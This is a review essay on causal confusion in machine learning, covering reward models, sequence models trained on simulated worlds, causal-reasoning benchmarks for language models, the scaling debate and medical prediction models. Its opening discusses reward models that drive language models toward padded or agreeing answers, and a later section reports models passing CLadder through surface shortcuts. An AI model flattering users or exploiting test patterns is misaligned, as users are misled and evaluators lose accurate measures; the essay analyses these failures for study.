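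If raters choose a padded version of an answer over the original 60% of the time, they have a bias towards length. A reward model that also gives the padded version a 60% chance correctly represents the causal effect of padding on their approval. A language model trained on it will still become long-winded, but the fault lies in treating approval as the measure of quality. Similarly, raters may prefer answers that agree with them because their opinions are usually correct, or because they like agreement even when they are wrong. Asking the same question with the opposite opinion attached would distinguish these explanations.

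In Tien and colleagues' main experiments, the labels came from the true reward, so rater bias can't explain the failures. One of their additional experiments used a biased simulated rater, which gave less weight to the earlier parts of an attempt and counted a reward received 100 steps before the end at 37% of its value. A reward model that also gave the early parts less weight would have represented this rater's preferences accurately.

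Crome doesn't distinguish between the two errors. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on features such as accuracy, and they label pairs as ties based on this assumption, without having raters judge them. If raters really prefer longer answers, the method pushes the reward model away from what they would choose, which may be exactly what the developer wants. But a benchmark improvement then doesn't show how much of the original problem was causal confusion. Srivastava and colleagues also describe the important features as those whose relation to the reward would stay the same with different raters, which would include length if nearly all raters like long answers.

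If a reward model has mistaken length for what raters value, training it on raters' judgments of pairs in which one answer is padded would correct the mistake. But if the raters themselves are biased toward longer answers, they would prefer the padded ones too, and their judgments would only confirm the bias. Removing that bias takes a different standard, such as checking answers against known facts.

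## Experiments with sequence models trained on known worlds

It is hard to prove that a reward model has misunderstood what raters value, because nobody knows exactly what that is. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by building an artificial world. They write the equations that generate the data, then train a sequence model solely to predict that data. A sequence model predicts each item in a series from earlier items, as a language model does with words. The researchers then compare what the model implies with what the equations imply.

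A known world can also produce records of experiments. The proofs about learning from observation don't cover a model trained on these records, even if the model never acts during training.

### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) used behaviour cloning to train agents on recordings of an expert that experiments. Each episode has five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. The expert sets each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observes how the others change. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention.

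In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and in one version D was the best variable to set. An agent that had only memorised which variables affected E in training would have failed. The trained agents ran their own experiments, used the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices also matched the expert's significantly more often than those of any of four simpler rules, including rules based on correlations.

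The agents needed to experiment during the test. They performed much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing. More varied training also helped them generalise. The main experiment used 1,277 graph structures. Agents trained on 428 generalised less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

Another version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agents learned to experiment only on those five, even for combinations that never appeared in training.

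These results show that passive data can teach a causal strategy. Lampinen and colleagues quote Judea Pearl's argument that a system optimising some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its objective. They reply that passive data can include the results of other people's experiments, which are still interventional even if the learner only reads about them.

But the results don't show that passive data can identify an unknown effect. An agent trained this way still couldn't determine from the 100-case table whether A causes B. It would only have learned to set A and observe what happens to B.

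The demonstrations were also unusually safe to imitate. The expert experimented on the variables in a fixed order from a random starting point, with random signs, so its choice of experiments gave no information about hidden facts. The experimental phase therefore couldn't produce self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of what the expert knew.

### Explanations as a tie-breaker

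Lampinen and colleagues also used a game with objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. In one set of training recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in all three, so "pick the odd colour", "pick the odd shape" and "pick the odd texture" fitted the recordings equally well.

The researchers trained agents to predict both the expert's actions and explanations of the results. Some agents learned from explanations about shape, others from ones about colour or texture. In the test, one object had a unique shape, another a unique colour and a third a unique texture. Agents tended to choose the object that was unique in the property their explanations had described.

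The recordings fit the possible causes equally well, and the explanations added the information needed to choose between them. The agents followed whichever feature their explanations mentioned, so they would presumably have learned a false cause just as firmly if the explanations had named one. A language model may similarly learn about causes from the explanations in its training text, including the mistaken ones.

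Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word, played a text version of the game. Its prompt contained four example games in which the rewarded feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model could then experiment and choose correctly in games where the third feature was rewarded, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

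### Observations that fit two models

A network can also learn to predict the effects of interventions from observations alone if it trains on many simulated worlds. *ACTIVA* (Sauter, 2025) analyses the case where data is unlimited and the network is sufficiently flexible, and finds that the network predicts a mixture of the answers from all causal models that fit the observations. Each model's answer is weighted by how often the training simulator produces that model. Sauter tested this on one dataset that fitted two causal models, and the trained network returned the predicted mixture.

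For the 100-case table, P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 0.75 if A causes B and 0.5 if B causes A. The network should output 0.625 if the simulator produces the two models equally often, and 0.725 if it produces A → B nine times as often. Both outputs are reasonable given the uncertainty, but they differ only because of how often the simulator produces each model. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) describes another transformer that averages over causal models in this way.

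### A transformer trained on orbits

A model can also predict very accurately without learning the law a physicist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, with up to ten planets in each. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from predicting that every planet stays where it is.

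Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from very little data:

- The researchers make up a quantity that depends only on the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
- They fine-tune the model on 100 examples of this quantity, which means training it a little further on a new task.
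- They record its predictions for other sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 such datasets.

A model that represents orbits by their Newtonian state should make similar predictions for similar states. This model often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

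For a larger set of solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search found Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true state.

Vafa and colleagues took models trained on the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. When the models learned other new tasks, they also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. This suggests that next-move prediction had taught them mainly to track which moves are legal, since predicting the next legal move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

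### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Some of the evidence against the orbit model is weaker than it looks. The main simulations left out the planets' pull on one another and treated the sun as fixed, so a planet's mass had no effect on its recorded positions. A planet twice as heavy would follow the same path, although the force on it would be twice as large. The model therefore couldn't learn the planets' masses from the orbit data, whereas the simple method received them as input.

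This doesn't explain all the failures. Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in our own solar system separately for each orbit, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant, and the model still predicted them poorly. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on their masses. The search produced m₁/eʳ, which is still not Newton's law.

The strange formulas are also easy to overinterpret, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule. Five different formulas are good evidence that the model hadn't learned one consistent law of force, but they don't show that it had learned five wrong laws.

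Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own initially random code, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. After training, the best linear fit to the codes explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Without an accurate representation of distance, a model can't calculate a force that depends on it.

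The bins are also coarse, at 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Over a week, gravity pulls the Earth about 0.0145 units, or about one bin, away from where a straight line through its last two positions would put it. For a planet ten times as far from the sun, this displacement is a hundredth of a bin, so the model needs many past positions to detect it.

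Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet and a sun of constant mass. These models received exact coordinates instead of bins, and the researchers added noise to the inputs during training to stop errors from building up. The result depended on how many past positions the model could use:

| Past positions available | Force readable from the network (R²) | Shape of the ellipse readable (R²) |
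|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

R² is 1 for a perfect reading. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler's laws would suggest. With two positions it can't, and a good prediction nearly amounts to a calculation of the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

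The models with longer histories also predicted more accurately. Prediction error therefore favoured the ellipses, and the researchers got forces only by withholding information.

In a blog post, *kepler newton*, Liu argues that the transformer has learned a valid model other than Newton's. This is reasonable for undisturbed planets, since both models predict the same path, but their predictions differ after an intervention. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, and a push in its direction of travel raises its speed by 10%. Its new orbit will reach a distance of 1.53. A model that continues the old circle will still predict a distance of 1, while one that calculates forces from the latest positions can predict the new path.

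Liu and colleagues only speculate that the force model would work better in unfamiliar situations. Vafa and colleagues' tests measure how well the model's knowledge transfers to new outputs. They show that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a reusable model of the mechanism, but they don't show that the transformer has learned something false about what would happen if someone pushed a planet.

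### When correlation and effect have opposite signs

A more direct test of causal belief is to ask a model about interventions in a world where the correlation has the opposite sign from the causal effect. Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. The drug helps, but patients on high doses still recover less often because they were sicker to begin with. If the records omit how sick the patients were, the drug looks harmful.

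In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) built artificial worlds with this structure, using 5 to 12 variables. A hidden confounder made X and Y correlate negatively, although raising X raised Y. A transformer with 25.7 million parameters read four or more records from a world and then predicted Y after do(X = x), for five values of x. Xun fitted a straight line to the five predictions and counted a slope above 0.05 as right, one below −0.05 as reversed, and anything in between as flat.

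In one experiment, Xun varied the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100%, while the prompt always contained observational records. The slope's magnitude grew from 0.17 to 0.38, but its sign remained wrong. The slope had the right sign in 50% of worlds when training included no interventional examples, and in 40% when all the examples were interventional.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because experiments in other worlds can't reveal the effect of X in a new world, and observations from the new world don't determine it either when there is a hidden confounder. The model could still have predicted a positive effect, since the effect was positive in every training world. Instead it followed the correlation. Xun points out that the correlation has the right sign for most pairs of variables, because few pairs have a hidden confounder.

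Xun then varied the kind of record in the prompt. Each row of the table describes a separate model, trained and tested with one kind of prompt. All three models were trained only on interventional examples.

| Records in the prompt | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

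Each row covers the same 50 worlds. The four reversals in the last row are about as many as measurement error would produce. Even a perfectly fitted line through a few noisy experiments sometimes slopes the wrong way, and in Xun's simulations this happened 9% of the time after averaging over eight sets of records.

The middle row is the most informative, because those prompts contained direct evidence about the effect and the model still reversed it in 19 worlds. To find out why, Xun changed the prompts without retraining the model. Increasing the number of interventions from two to four didn't help, but with the observations removed, the model was right in seven of nine worlds. The model's average slope went from −9% to 56% of the true slope. So the model had learned to use interventional evidence, but observations in the prompt stopped it from doing so.

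With four interventions in the prompt, the model did worse as observations were added. It was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four. In a separate comparison over 33 worlds, it was right in 16 with the true observations, 21 with observations from a different world, and 25 when zeros replaced the values. Unrelated numbers therefore lowered accuracy, and the misleading correlation in the true observations apparently lowered it further.

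### How much the reversal result supports

The score of 41 out of 50 overstates how well the model reads experiments. Every training world had a positive effect, so a model that ignored its prompt and always predicted an increase would have scored 50. Xun exposed this problem using worlds converted from CLadder, a published set of causal questions. Among 27 converted worlds with a negative effect, the model trained on interventions alone predicted the wrong direction in 24.

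Xun then retrained the models on worlds with positive and negative effects. The model with only interventions in its prompts recovered 74% of the true slope on average in worlds like those in training, so it could infer the direction from experiments. The model with mixed prompts had a slope close to zero. On the converted worlds, the bias towards positive answers remained after retraining.

The effects were weaker in models with 0.93 billion parameters. With only interventions in the prompt, the larger model was right in 14 of 50 worlds (28%) and flat in 33. With mixed prompts, it gave readable answers in 44 worlds and was right in 12 of them (27%). Adding observations therefore barely changed the share of right answers, but it still raised the share of reversals from 6% to 32%. Xun trained the larger models for the same number of steps as the small ones and can't say whether their size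 or the training recipe weakened the effects.

The study has a single author and covers one family of artificial worlds. Three training runs of the small mixed-prompt model gave nearly identical results, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in training. Independent replication would still be valuable, especially with larger models trained for longer.

*DoTime* (2026) also supports parts of the account. It compares pairs of same-size models on artificial time series. One model in each pair was trained with interventional records in its prompts, and the other with only observational records. The model trained with interventional records identified the direction of the effect more often in all three causal structures tested and at all four series lengths. The gap was largest when a confounder affected both variables. However, the test worlds came from the same generator as the training worlds,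 and no prompt in this comparison combined conflicting kinds of evidence.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in networks that aren't sequence models. A network trained in the ordinary way on a mixture of observational and interventional data predicted one of two variables barely better than chance under intervention. Sampling the interventional data more often improved accuracy under intervention, though it remained far below accuracy on observations. The change also lowered accuracy on observations, because the network relied less on a spurious cue that helped there.

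*CausalNTP* (2026) proposes changing training so that a next-word predictor depends only on the direct causes of what it predicts. Its proof assumes that training selects the simplest of the functions that predict best. Shah and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt this, because their networks kept an easy rule and memorised its exceptions even though another feature explained every example. The method also uses training samples that list causes before their effects, so in its artificial world somebody has to supply the causal order that the network is supposed to follow.

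## Tests of large language models and the dispute about scale

A language model learns from existing text, so during this training it only observes. But unlike most observational data, text includes reports of experiments and explicit statements about what causes what.

Suppose the training text includes the 100-case table of A and B, which fits A → B and B → A equally well. It also includes a report that, in 100 new cases, researchers set A to 1 and found B = 1 in 75 of them. If B → A were true, B would equal 1 in about 50 of these cases, so a model that implies B → A gives the reported result a probability roughly 480,000 times lower than a model that implies A → B. Next-word prediction therefore favours the correct explanation, A → B, even though the network never set A itself.

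In this way, a model can learn that A causes B without being able to work it out from data, just as most people know that smoking causes lung cancer without having read the studies. Tests of language models therefore have to separate remembered causal facts from causal inference, which has proved difficult.

### Early tests of recall and inference

In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT models on pairs of named variables. A typical question of this kind is whether a town's altitude affects its temperature or the other way round. Xun describes their results on causal common sense as strong. The names matter a great deal, because for someone with only two unlabelled columns of numbers, A → B and B → A would fit the data equally well.

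*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a dataset of more than 200,000 pairs, each containing a statement about correlations and a causal claim. A claim is valid only if it follows from the correlations. For example, the claim that X causes Y is valid if the correlations fit only X → Y ← Z, and invalid if they fit X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z equally well. The test therefore measures whether a model can recognise when different causal explanations fit the correlations equally well. According to Xun, language models performed near chance.

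Some of this failure came from how researchers prompted the models. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) split each problem into fixed subquestions that follow the PC algorithm. This standard method links every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. The prompts improved results in all five models tested, even when the variable names and wording changed. The models could evidently carry out many of the steps but didn't reliably choose them unprompted.

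### What a high score on CLadder means

In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates causal questions and calculates the answers. Each question describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities and has a yes-or-no answer. The questions cover ten kinds of causal reasoning across observation, intervention and counterfactuals.

A made-up example shows why such a question has to include the causal graph. Half of all patients take a drug. Of those who take it, 80% are severely ill, compared with 20% of those who don't. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 70% without it. These figures fit two causal explanations. If doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were already severely ill, the drug raises the overall recovery rate from 50% to 70%. If the drug itself makes the illness severe, it lowers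 the overall rate from 62% to 58%.

Early models scored slightly above chance on CLadder, and current models that reason before answering regularly score over 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that this improvement is probably not due to causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions with the original program and found that many have a shortcut. In questions about average effects, the first two probabilities and the choice between "increase" and "decrease" give the right answer almost every time, even though a question can contain up to seven probabilities.

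A random forest, a simple method that averages many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using only superficial features of the text. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models that had probably never seen CLadder. Their accuracy started at between 52% and 64%, then passed 80% after 2,000 labelled examples and 94% after 16,000. The models ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which suggests that they were learning something easy.

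The researchers then deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the questions no longer had a determinate answer. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because if comparing two numbers nearly always works, a good statistician without the graph would also compare them and score well. The result does show that a high score on CLadder doesn't require the graph.

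A stronger result is that models with high accuracy on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar design and wording. Clarke and colleagues think the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data in their training text. They can't check this for commercial models, and they report that Pacchiardi and colleagues had earlier ranked CLadder among the tests least vulnerable to such shortcuts.

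Other recent tests also give reasons for caution. *CausalFlip* (2026) has separate sets of questions about confounders, chains and colliders (variables with two causes). It argues that models can often do well on traditional reasoning tests by exploiting associations in meaning. *METER* (2026) asks questions at every level of the causal hierarchy about the same context, leaving out questions that models could answer without the context. Irrelevant details misled the models on causal discovery, and their answers about interventions and counterfactuals often did not follow the context. A model that relies on remembered facts would make the second kind of error whenever the context describes an unusual situation.

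Language models have done better on some simple inferences. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared four models with people on judgements about colliders. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each occur on 30% of days, independently, and either one wets the grass. If the grass is wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.59, but it should fall back to 0.3 once we learn that it rained. GPT-3.5's answers on such tasks were often nonsensical, while GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude were often closer to the correct probabilities than people were. Newer models have since replaced all four.

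### Seeing a cause where there is none

People often believe in a causal link that the evidence doesn't support, which psychologists call an illusion of causality. In the usual test, 40% of patients who took a pill recover, and so do 40% of those who didn't. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) adapted this test for language models by describing 20 to 100 cases in words and asking for an answer from 0 to 100. A later study of medical scenarios, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning? Insights from Contingency Judgment* (2025), found that all three models tested systematically inferred causes without justification.

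How bad this is depends on the number of cases and on which prior assumptions are reasonable. Suppose half of all pills raise recovery from a known rate of 40% to 60%, and the rest do nothing. If 4 of 10 patients on the pill recover, the probability that it works is still 31%, so a rating well above zero would be defensible. If 20 of 50 recover, the probability falls below 2%. Ratings based on sound reasoning should therefore fall as the number of cases grows, while ratings that reflect a real illusion may not.

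This error also differs from the confusion between shorts and ice cream, because here there is no correlation to misread. It may arise because people write much more about pills that work than about pills that don't. Training on human text can pass on human biases as well as knowledge, and more text of the same kind wouldn't necessarily correct this error.

### What models know about populations

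*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested a separate question, whether language models have learned the correlations in the first place, by comparing them with ten large sources of data on the US population, including the census, health surveys and arrest statistics. One task asks whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. The researchers took the model's estimate either from the relative probabilities it gave "yes" and "no" as the next word, or from its answer when asked for a percentage.

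A model scores 100 on a task if its probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and 0 if they are no better than an uninformed guess such as 50:50. If the true figure is 30%, a model that answers 40% has half the error of the 50:50 guess and scores 50.

| | One known characteristic | Two to five known characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score, from yes-or-no answers | 22 | 17 |
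| Best average score, from stated percentages | 41 | 33 |

The low scores in the first row partly reflect the method. A model trained to give the most likely answer may put nearly all its probability on "no" for a 16-year-old, even if it would state a sensible percentage when asked for one.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, beat the openly available models on a subset of 63 tasks but did poorly. A rule that gives the correct overall average for everyone, whatever their age or sex, scored 46 on these tasks. Plečko and colleagues note that if the scale were reset so that this rule scored zero, every model would score close to zero. On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 0, it scored 0 again when it could search the web.

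Plečko and colleagues conclude from these results that the models' knowledge of interventions must also be limited, because causal assumptions don't determine the effects of interventions without the right observational probabilities. This is true of a model that has to calculate the effects, but a language model may have read the result of a randomised trial, which gives the effect directly. Someone can know that a vaccine halves the risk of a disease without knowing how common the disease is among 45-year-old women. The benchmark is better evidence that models can't be trusted to estimate an effect from remembered statistics than that they know little about interventions.

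### Causal parrots

In 2023 Zečević and colleagues suggested that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without understanding them. *RAudit* (2026) describes the question as still significantly disputed. On the parrot view, a model should do well on familiar facts and badly where the training text lacks the answer or gets it wrong. Strong results on named pairs and poor results on Corr2Cause fit this pattern.

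One reply is that a causal claim can be correct about interventions even if the model is only repeating it. If a model has read that smoking causes cancer and advises a smoker to stop, its causal belief is correct in the sense used here. Most human knowledge of science also comes from books and teachers. But the reply applies only to questions that somebody has already answered, so it does not cover a company asking a model why its own sales fell last month.

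Another reply relies on tests with unfamiliar words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns in their questions with nonsense words, accuracy hardly changed, so the models weren't simply reciting known facts about those nouns. But Clarke and colleagues' findings suggest that a model may have learned how the test's author writes questions, which is neither recitation nor reasoning. New nonsense words wouldn't rule this out if the sentences and the pattern of numbers stayed the same.

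*RAudit* proposes to test a model's understanding with short stories that each contain a trap, such as reverse causation, while pressing the model to accept the wrong conclusion. It scores the model separately on rejecting invalid claims and on accepting valid ones. Without the second score, a model that answered every claim with "correlation isn't causation" would appear to do very well.

### Kirk and Krueger's argument against scale

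The most direct argument that scale won't solve the problem comes from *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* (2022), by the machine learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger. They argue that training ever larger networks on ever larger fixed datasets with a simple loss leaves models causally confused, and that collecting more varied data doesn't help unless the data also show which conditions each example came from.

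The shorts and ice cream example comes from theirs. The sun shines on half of all days in a sunny town and on one day in five in a dull town. The man's habits are the same in both. A model trains on equal numbers of days from each town without being told each day's town or weather.

| | Sunny town | Dull town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(ice cream \| shorts) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| P(ice cream \| do(shorts)) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

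The model's output is 0.70, which is wrong for both towns. (The average is actually nearer to 0.74, because more of the days with shorts come from the sunny town.) More data from both towns would only make the model more certain of 0.70, and adding towns would produce a different average. Kirk and Krueger's printed formula weights sunny and dull days by their overall frequency when it should use their frequency among days with shorts, but this doesn't affect the argument.

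Kirk and Krueger add that people will use these models to act. A model's actions can create conditions that its training data never contained. For example, a man might wear shorts because the model told him to. They think this problem is likely to prevent scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent them from understanding those concepts, and even less likely to prevent them from being highly competent.

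The table contains two errors. Answering 0.70 instead of 0.74 or 0.62 is a forecasting error that comes from not knowing the town. Using any of those three numbers to decide whether to hand out shorts is a causal error, and knowing the town isn't enough to correct it. Several replies to Kirk and Krueger address only one of these errors.

### Replies from human text and from context

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, replied that the training text is full of people discussing causes, both informally and in scientific papers. To predict such text, a model has to learn both particular facts and general principles, such as that correlation isn't causation. He added that he had learned most of his science by reading rather than by running experiments.

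This reply addresses exact ties, because a reported experiment can provide new information that breaks one. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with explanations support the reply in a small setting, although false explanations would presumably have misled their agents. Sceptics in the discussion with Evans accepted that models would learn to imitate human talk about causes, but doubted that they would learn to reason about causes robustly. The sceptics would have predicted a gap like the one between CLadder and CounterBench.

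Another reply is that the model can often infer the missing label. A diary that mentions sea breezes or a particular bus route may reveal the town, and for text in general the style may reveal the website. Training rewards this inference, because on days with shorts, knowing the town lowers the average loss by about 0.008, a small difference of the kind found in a near tie.

Knowing the town corrects the forecasts and can also help with the causal question. If shorts made people want ice cream in the same way everywhere, P(ice cream | shorts) would be the same in both towns. If ice cream made people wear shorts, P(shorts | ice cream) would be the same, but it is 0.74 in one town and 0.50 in the other. A hidden common cause that is rarer in the dull town explains both changes. Inferred labels can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the data equally well, if we assume that the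 towns differ in only one mechanism. But the loss doesn't reward a model for drawing this conclusion, because the model can store a separate forecast for each town.

Plečko and colleagues' results suggest that models made limited use even of labels they were given. The questions stated a person's age, sex or other characteristics outright, but the models did little or no better than a single average for everyone. The study didn't include the newest models, so its results may not apply to them.

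### Replies from compression

Some commenters expect confused patterns to disappear as models get better at compressing their data. A model that stores one fact about the sun can use it to predict shorts, ice cream, sunscreen and crowded beaches, whereas a direct link from shorts to ice cream explains only those two. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a reply posted under the article, similarly argues that a deep network can discover a hidden variable for itself, such as whatever makes shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together. Kirk and Krueger answered that, without labels or interventions, static data can never establish which of a model's guesses about hidden variables is right.

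Counting parameters shows that each side is partly right. With three yes-or-no items, a model with one hidden yes-or-no cause needs 7 numbers, one for how often the cause occurs and two for each item. A model with no hidden cause, in which the items may affect one another freely, also needs 7. With four items, the hidden-cause model needs 9 numbers and the other needs 15. If the hidden cause is real, both models can still fit the data exactly, so likelihood can't separate them, but the hidden-cause model gives a shorter description. Compression can therefore break some exact ties when many observed variables share a cause. It can't distinguish A → B from B → A in a table of two variables, because both descriptions have the same length.

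Training also has to find the shorter description, which it failed to do in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature. In the behaviour-cloning study on video games, by contrast, predictions generally became more sensitive to the images as models and datasets grew. This is evidence about explanations that fit the data almost, but not exactly, equally well.

Kirk and Krueger's example of a possible failure in a large model may also be a near tie. The image generator DALL-E 2 had trouble with a green stop sign, perhaps because nearly all stop signs in its training data were red. One commenter argued that CLIP, the component that matches pictures with captions, rarely had to distinguish pictures as similar as a green sign among red flowers and a red sign among green leaves. If so, training on more such pairs should fix the problem without changing the objective.

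### Whether later training corrects the rest

After passive training, developers fine-tune language models on human preferences and let them attempt tasks. One reply to Kirk and Krueger is that a confused model would fail at first and then learn from its failures. This can settle which of several equally well-fitting explanations is right about the effects of the model's own actions. It still can't separate features that always occur together in the training tasks, such as the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

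Kirk and Krueger replied that it matters how the later training works. If developers merely continue next-word prediction on newer data, the model will pick up whatever correlations hold in that data. Training the model on the results of its own actions would be better, but a sudden change caused by the model itself could do harm before any retraining. They considered the most uncertain part of their argument to be whether fine-tuning can correct false correlations learned earlier, and whether a practical amount of data would be enough.

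Experiments since then support a limited version of the reply. Douglas and colleagues' padlock model largely stopped overestimating its own chances after further training on its own games, but it hardly got better at opening the lock. In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, repeatedly collecting new comparisons of the policy's behaviour didn't repair the learned reward. For large language models the evidence is harder to interpret, because the models that reason before answering differ from older ones in size, data and training. Their higher scores on CLadder can't show which of these changes helped, or how much of the gain, if any, comes from causal reasoning.

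## Records of medical models built for real use

Some of the best-documented cases of causal confusion outside the laboratory come from medicine. Hospital records describe patients whom doctors were already treating, so a model trained on these records learns about the illness and the doctors' response to it together.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of its inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random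 patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

The project also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that project members thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

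Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, 25% would die if treated at home, and 11% of all other patients die. These figures are made up, but they show the problem:

P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)) = 0.25

A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients matches the records. But if a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, these patients' risk rises to 25%. More records from the same hospitals would only confirm the 5% estimate.

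The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as removing asthmatic patients from the training data. They still decided against using the networks, because they couldn't read them to look for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive care and therefore seem to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, but they could change that weight by hand. They never confirmed that the networks had learned the asthma rule, but reasonably inferred it because a simpler model had.

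Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained a model that adds up a separate term for each feature and for some pairs of features:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Doctors can inspect each term of Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so making it readable didn't reduce accuracy here. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in those two groups, like those with asthma, receive earlier or more aggressive care.

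They suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. This is safer than deleting the asthma input and retraining, because a retrained model could recover part of the pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls setting the term to zero a conservative edit, since asthmatic patients may really be at above-average risk. The records don't contain the correct value for the term. Finding it would require withholding intensive care from asthmatic patients, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting such data would be unethical.

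### Mistaken models and misread forecasts

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under existing care. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments, because they could mistake its correct forecast for the risk a patient would face without intensive care.

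Other models give output that would be wrong for some patients even if nobody acted on it, such as when a model misses a collapsed lung. The predictions for asthmatic patients, by contrast, are right as long as those patients keep getting their existing care.

### Chest drains in X-rays

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

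In the test images, 80% of collapsed lungs had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on the patients for whom it would be most useful, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed.

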